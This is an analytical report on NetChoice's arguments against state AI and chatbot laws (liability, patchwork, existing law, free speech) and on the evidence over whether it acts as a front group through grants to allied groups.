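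Under the section, the bill's own remedies would not prevent people from bringing existing kinds of lawsuits, and it did not create a new kind. Bos complained partly that companies would face both, which is a reasonable concern about duplication. But she also objected to applying product liability to AI at all, as she did in the Missouri testimony that NetChoice (2026) published two weeks earlier. The Missouri bill went further by declaring AI systems to be products.

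Bos also argued that SB 316 would cover productivity software and business reporting tools. The version of the bill in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Companion Model Safety Act* makes this doubtful, because it defines a companion as a product designed to "simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship". The definition also includes remembering a user's preferences, but that would not be enough by itself.

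Bos has opposed federal rules on similar grounds. In NetChoice's 2026 press statement *CHATBOTS Shouldn't Be Legislative Vehicles for Government Censorship*, she objected that the CHATBOT Act, a Senate bill, would make people prove their identity to use AI tools.

### The cost of differing state laws

Hedger told Connecticut that each state "defines key terms differently" and sets different thresholds, and that small companies cannot afford the lawyers needed to keep up. Others share the concern about differing state rules. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and warned of a patchwork. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, think Illinois has added to a patchwork.

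Illinois lawmakers, however, modelled SB 315 on laws in California and New York to further a national standard that they say Congress has failed to provide, according to CBS News' *Pritzker signs new Illinois law creating accountability for artificial intelligence developers*. Davis Wright Tremaine, one of the law firms NetChoice pays, supports their account in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), which finds that all three states use "the same core regulatory template". IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that Connecticut's thresholds for advanced models are also similar to those in Illinois.

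The patchwork argument is therefore fairly weak for the most advanced models, where the main difference between state laws is the Illinois audit. It is stronger for chatbots and hiring, where states regulate a wider range of companies in more varied ways. Even there, counts of bills exaggerate the problem, since most bills never become law. Hedger also wrote that many state duties "directly conflict", but he gave no example of two that a company could not obey at once. Rules that merely differ are expensive to follow, but a company can still obey all of them.

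A national law might not give NetChoice what it wants either. According to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026), the White House was offering Congress a deal in June 2026 that would block state AI laws in return for federal online safety laws, including age verification. NetChoice has spent years fighting age verification in court.

### Whether existing law is enough

The best evidence for this argument in the Connecticut testimony is a memorandum by the state's attorney general, which explains how consumer protection, privacy and discrimination laws apply to AI. The free-speech group FIRE takes a similar view in *AI is new — the laws that govern it don't have to be*, which welcomed the veto of a Virginia AI bill. But the attorney general's memorandum shows only that existing laws apply to AI, not that they are sufficient.

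Mary Edly-Allen, the Illinois senator who sponsored SB 315, wants safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", as the Illinois Senate Democrats quoted her. Most of the laws NetChoice cites punish a company after it has deceived or harmed someone, and don't require an AI developer to publish a safety plan or have it checked. Her argument is a good answer to NetChoice where the possible harm is very large, because a lawsuit afterwards would be a poor remedy. It is weaker for ordinary consumer fraud, where the FTC can already act.

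Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, argued for AB 1064, the California bill that Lilly opposed. After Newsom vetoed it, Weiss told StateScoop that the bill "had the potential to save children's lives".

NetChoice's position on product liability makes it harder to accept its argument that existing law is enough. That argument holds only if people harmed by AI can use existing law, and product liability is one of the main ways to sue over a dangerous product.

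### Whether AI output is protected speech

In her testimony on the Michigan bill, published by NetChoice (2026), Bos described a chatbot as a medium for ideas and information, like books, films and newspapers. Corbin Barthold, whom NetChoice hired as a senior litigation fellow, gave a more careful version of this argument at a Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026) panel on 22 September 2026. He first argued that users have a right to receive information even from a source that has no rights of its own, just as they have a right to read Aristotle. He said they also have a right to use tools for speech, so a state cannot get around the First Amendment by taxing a newspaper's ink.

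Barthold turned to AI companies only after that. He considers their decisions about training data, humour and how readily a chatbot agrees with its user to be expressive. Megan Iorio of EPIC, the privacy group that often opposes NetChoice, thought this view too broad. She accepted that some of the things developers do are expressive, "but a lot of them are not", and said the difficulty is telling which are which. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology largely agreed with Barthold on users' rights, but added that the First Amendment "has never been absolute" and that it is unclear who should be liable when a chatbot's information leads to harm.

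The disagreement affects how far states can regulate companion chatbots. Barthold's view suggests that making a chatbot flatter its user or act emotionally dependent on the user's attention is expression, so a state would need a very strong justification to forbid it. On Iorio's view, a court could treat at least some of those features as product design and let the state regulate them.

The courts have not settled whether AI output is protected speech. NetChoice relies heavily on *Moody v. NetChoice*, the 2024 Supreme Court case on social media moderation, but Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote in a separate opinion that handing decisions to an AI tool might change the analysis. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that Character.AI's chatbot output was speech. NetChoice's *Artificial Intelligence* lists two briefs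 supporting requests by Character.AI and Google for an immediate appeal.

NetChoice's arguments about speech and liability are also in tension. Bos told Missouri and Illinois that companies should not face product liability for emergent AI behaviour that they did not program. But the less control a company has over a chatbot's answer, the harder it is to call it the company's own expression. Barthold's argument avoids this problem because it rests on users' rights, and a reader can have a right to information that nobody deliberately wrote.

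## Is NetChoice a front group? The charge, the evidence and the replies

Critics use "front group" to mean an organization that presents itself as independent while serving funders who stay out of public view. Michelle Kuppersmith, who directs a watchdog group, applied the term to NetChoice and other trade groups in Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2023).

The charge that NetChoice is a front group combines three claims: that it hides its backers, that companies use it to fight laws they publicly endorse, and that it pays seemingly independent groups to repeat its arguments. The term doesn't fit NetChoice well, because anyone can look up its main members. It better fits some of the groups NetChoice funds, especially Patriot Voices, a conservative group that got more than three-quarters of its 2024 revenue from NetChoice.

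### Whether NetChoice hides its backers

NetChoice publishes its members' names and repeats many of them in court. TikTok's membership was visible enough to become a political problem in 2024. NetChoice does not disclose how much each member pays, which is a gap, but the law allows any trade association to keep that secret.

The best evidence of concealment is Carl Szabo's testimony against a child safety bill before a Maryland Senate committee. He introduced himself only as a "lifelong Maryland resident" and a "parent", according to Campaign for Accountability. A Democratic senator challenged him for not disclosing his connection to large technology companies. Szabo rejected that description and called NetChoice a "small business". In 2022 it had only 12 employees but $34.1m in revenue.

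This account comes from a critic, and the committee's recording would show exactly what Szabo said. If the account is accurate, he misled the committee about whom he represented. But this was one hearing, and the AI testimony and letters that Szabo, Hedger and Bos signed carry NetChoice's name.

NetChoice can also shield its members without hiding who they are, because the headlines name NetChoice and few readers look up its members. In Marketplace's *How NetChoice became Big Tech’s ally against social media regulation* (2024), Bloomberg Law reporter Isaiah Poritz said that NetChoice "gives cover" to companies that would rather not speak on issues such as child safety.

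### Whether members use it to fight laws they endorse

Accountable Tech, a group that campaigns against the large platforms, makes the fullest version of this charge in *The Two Faces of Big Tech*. The document is undated, but the latest event in it is from 12 February 2024, and Accountable Tech linked to it on 15 March in its *Interested Parties Memorandum* (2024).

It sets a company's public statements, under "public claims", beside NetChoice's lawsuits and lobbying, under "private actions", and attributes those actions to the company. None of its four sets of examples concerns AI.

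| Company | What it said in public | What NetChoice did | Same law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snap and X | Supported the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), a bill in Congress | Criticised KOSA | Yes |
| Google | Praised laws based on "age-appropriate design principles" | Sued California over its Age-Appropriate Design Code and opposed similar bills elsewhere | Same type of law |
| Meta | Said it gives parents tools and controls | Sued Arkansas and Utah over parental consent laws | No |
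| TikTok | Said it works to keep children under 13 off the app | Sued Ohio over a law requiring parental consent for under-16s | No |

Only the Snap and X example shows companies endorsing a bill that NetChoice opposed. Two of the three NetChoice statements quoted against them are from July 2023, six months before either company endorsed the bill. The third, an article on KOSA's legal problems, appeared on 5 February 2024, within two weeks of both endorsements, so NetChoice did keep opposing a bill that two of its members said they supported.

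Accountable Tech overstated even this example when it described Snap and X as "funding lawsuits to overturn KOSA". KOSA was still a bill, so no lawsuit could overturn it. The article Accountable Tech cited was about NetChoice's cases against state laws.

The Google example has some force, because Google praised a kind of law that its trade association was fighting in court. The Meta and TikTok examples are weak, because a company can offer parents controls and still think a state should not require parental consent.

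Accountable Tech also counted 27 states where NetChoice was working "to overturn tech regulations", but most of the links it gives lead to testimony or letters against bills. It named Apple, without giving an example, as one of the companies working through NetChoice. Apple is not on the member list that Bartlett Cleland swore to that November.

NetChoice's tax returns don't show which member's money paid for which case, so Accountable Tech's statement that "Meta funds lawsuit against Arkansas parental consent law" implies a more direct role for Meta than the evidence supports.

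To make the same charge about AI, a critic would need to show that a member publicly endorsed a particular AI bill that NetChoice opposed. An example would be a statement from Google or Meta in favour of Illinois SB 315, which Amy Bos asked to have vetoed. General remarks by a chief executive in favour of AI regulation would not be enough.

### Whom NetChoice funds

Schedule I of NetChoice's tax return lists the groups it gives grants to. The table shows the largest repeated and single grants. The 2022 and 2024 figures come from Siviq, and the 2023 figures come from Cause IQ and from *Netchoice*, a page in Kindora's database for fundraisers.

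| Recipient | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45Committee | $2,110,000 | | |
| TechFreedom | $450,000 | $250,000 | $365,000 |
| Patriot Voices | | | $580,000 |
| Competitive Enterprise Institute | $150,000 | $100,000 | $125,000 |
| Committee to Unleash Prosperity | $55,000 | $95,000 | $185,000 |
| Stop Child Predators | | $210,000 | |
| American Enterprise Institute | $50,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
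| All grants | $3,570,000 | $1,305,000 | $2,355,500 |

(A blank means no grant or, for 2023, none above $20,000.)

NetChoice made 18 grants in 2022, 28 in 2023 and 30 in 2024, which made up roughly a tenth of its spending each year. Most of the recipients are free-market think tanks, including many that work in a single state. NetChoice described the purpose of the grants as "general support".

The years in the table are tax years. Kindora dates each grant a year later, apparently by when NetChoice filed the return, so it lists the Patriot Voices grant under 2025. Anyone who combines Kindora's list with a source that uses tax years could count the same $580,000 twice. Searches by name can also miss grants, because Patriot Voices appears as "Patiot Voices" and TechFreedom as two words in NetChoice's 2024 return.

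The largest grant, of $2.11m, is the hardest to explain. 45Committee says it does issue advocacy on subjects including taxes, regulation, the federal judiciary and foreign policy. Kindora lists the grant among NetChoice's "recent grants", but Cause IQ confirms that it is from tax year 2022.

45Committee's financial year ends in March, and it reported $4.2m of revenue for the year to March 2022 and none for the following year. If both organisations reported correctly, NetChoice probably paid the grant between January and March 2022, and the grant made up half of 45Committee's revenue for that financial year. Neither organisation's return links the grant to a technology bill or to AI.

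### Patriot Voices and Stop Child Predators

Rick Santorum, a former Republican senator, and his wife Karen founded Patriot Voices in 2012. The group has campaigned against KOSA, which NetChoice also opposes. Issue One's *New tax documents detail how Big Tech underwrites advocacy efforts* reports that NetChoice gave Patriot Voices $580,000 in 2024, over 75% of its revenue. Patriot Voices' tax return, in Siviq's *Patriot Voices Inc*, lists revenue of $738,558, which makes the share 79%.

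NetChoice did not create Patriot Voices, which raised $2.4m in 2021 and has long campaigned on paid family leave, abortion and religious freedom. But Patriot Voices' return for 2024 also describes developing a "pro-family coalition" to help parents keep their children safe online. Patriot Voices developed this coalition in the same year that NetChoice, a trade association for social media companies, became its main funder, and it opposed the main federal bill on the subject. This is the strongest evidence that NetChoice has paid another group to deliver its message.

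The public could not have learned of the grant when the Senate passed KOSA in 2024, by 91 votes to 3. Patriot Voices did not sign its 2024 return until 14 November 2025, and the public copy does not show its contributors' names, so the grant appears only on NetChoice's return.

The other case is Stop Child Predators, which has a charity called the Partnership and an advocacy arm called the Coalition. Issue One reports that the Coalition raised $210,000 in 2023, all of it from NetChoice, but Cause IQ names the Partnership as the recipient. Issue One is probably right, because the Partnership raised only about $125,000 in 2023 and 2024 combined, almost all of it from Meta.

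That makes Stop Child Predators heavily dependent on technology money, but Issue One describes the group as supporting tougher penalties and monitoring for sex offenders, and does not show that it repeated NetChoice's arguments against regulation. The Coalition raised another $95,000 in 2024 from unidentified sources, and NetChoice's grants for that year do not include it.

### The groups that filed briefs for NetChoice

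By the time its cases against the Texas and Florida content moderation laws reached the Supreme Court, NetChoice had given more than $800,000 to groups that filed amicus briefs on its side, according to The Intercept's *The Gaping Hole in Supreme Court Rules for Tracking Links Between Litigants* (2024). (An amicus brief comes from someone who is not a party to the case.)

NetChoice paid $750,000 of this in 2022 to the five groups The Intercept named: TechFreedom, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, the Pelican Institute, the Goldwater Institute and the National Taxpayers Union. TechFreedom filed its Supreme Court brief in December 2023. NetChoice's next return, not yet public when The Intercept published its article, shows that it gave TechFreedom another $250,000 in 2023.

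TechFreedom did not mention the money in its brief and did not have to, because the Supreme Court requires disclosure only of contributions "intended to fund the preparation or submission" of the brief. Ari Cohn, TechFreedom's free speech counsel, told The Intercept that "nobody may purchase our opinions or legal positions" and that nearly all its funding is general support. Krista Chavez, NetChoice's spokesperson, denied that NetChoice had paid any of the groups for briefs and said it gives only "general support with no strings attached".

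These replies answer the charge that NetChoice bought particular briefs, but not fully the concern about influence. A group that hopes for another general grant next year has a reason not to upset its funder, whatever the terms of the last one.

However, most of the signatories who supported NetChoice at the Court received no grant from it in 2022 or 2023, so it would be wrong to treat that support as mostly bought. NetChoice thanked 127 signatories of 44 briefs and made only 46 grants in those two years combined. ACLU's *NetChoice, LLC. v. Paxton* records that one of the briefs came from the American Civil Liberties Union, which is not among the recipients NetChoice listed for 2022 or 2024.

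NetChoice has also opposed stronger disclosure rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to Rule 29* (2024) describes a proposal for the federal appeals courts that would require a group filing an amicus brief to reveal whether a party had supplied 25% of its revenue in the past year. *Coalition Comments on Proposed Amendments to Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 29*, a joint letter that NetChoice published, argues that the changes would infringe First Amendment rights and burden the courts.

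At 79%, Patriot Voices would have been well over that threshold in 2024 if it had filed a brief for NetChoice. A judicial committee approved a disclosure rule in June 2025, according to *Some FRAP 29 amendments move forward* (2025). On the usual timetable it would have taken effect on 1 December 2026, and the current text of Rule 29 would confirm whether it did.

### What the grants prove about AI

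A grant proves that NetChoice paid a group, but not that the payment changed the group's views. Funders often choose groups that already agree with them, and a free-market think tank doesn't need to be paid to oppose regulation. There would be better evidence of influence if a group changed its position after a grant, took up a new subject, or never disagreed with its funder. Patriot Voices comes closest to showing such influence, because of how much it depended on NetChoice and what it worked on that year.

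None of this shows that NetChoice paid anyone to support preemption of state AI laws. The 2024 grants also came before Congress debated the ten-year moratorium in 2025. Any grants made during that debate would be reported on the return for tax year 2025.

The recipients most worth checking are those that publish on technology policy, such as TechFreedom, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, the American Enterprise Institute, the Reason Foundation and the American Legislative Exchange Council. A researcher could compare what each group wrote about preemption before and after its first NetChoice grant, and check whether it disclosed the money in its papers. Two of the recipients used to employ Patrick Hedger, which suggests that NetChoice and its grantees belong to the same political circle. That would explain much of their agreement even if NetChoice had paid them nothing.

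### NetChoice's free-market record

NetChoice's history offers some evidence that it is more than a mouthpiece. Poritz told Marketplace that it has always taken a libertarian or free-market legal position. It has sued Republican states as readily as Democratic ones, and its staff told him that their conservative credentials help them lobby against Republican bills. According to Poritz, companies value NetChoice because it will fight in court and in public, while many trade groups prefer to avoid public controversy. Its leaders, he said, "are willing to get into Twitter battles".

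NetChoice opposed taxes and trade barriers long before its revenue jumped in 2021, so its views did not come from that money. But those early campaigns also helped the online businesses that founded it. The campaigns can't show whether NetChoice acts from conviction or for its members, because either motive would have led it to the same position.

### When members disagree

A better test is an issue on which members disagree. Meta wants app stores to check users' ages, while Google and Apple, which run the largest stores, want individual apps to do it. Meta lobbied for laws in Utah and Louisiana that put the duty on the stores. NetChoice opposed all age verification laws and was fighting some of those Meta preferred, according to a 25 July 2025 Bloomberg article that the Tech Oversight Project republished.

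Meta was still a member of NetChoice at the time. Meta had already left Chamber of Progress, a rival trade group that also opposes the app-store bills, and had failed to persuade the Computer and Communications Industry Association to stop fighting them. It then formed a coalition with Spotify and Match Group. Three people told Bloomberg that Meta was also helping to fund the Digital Childhood Alliance, a coalition of conservative groups campaigning for the bills. Neither Meta nor the alliance answered directly when asked about this. If those sources are right, the alliance fits the definition of a front group better than NetChoice does.

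The dispute is good evidence that Meta does not control NetChoice. It is weaker evidence that NetChoice is independent of its members collectively, because Google is also a member and got the position it wanted. NetChoice has also opposed KOSA, which two other members, Snap and X, have publicly supported. Critics cite this as proof of hypocrisy, but it also suggests that NetChoice does not simply follow whatever a member says.

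On AI, NetChoice's members are most likely to divide between those that develop models and those that deploy them. NetChoice's request that the Federal Trade Commission hold deployers mainly responsible for informing consumers suits Google, Amazon and Meta better than it suits Etsy or Airbnb. No split comparable to the one over app stores has emerged yet. That one became visible only because Meta lobbied openly for laws that NetChoice opposed. A comparable test on AI would be a public objection from a deploying member, or a large developer's support for a state AI law that NetChoice was fighting.
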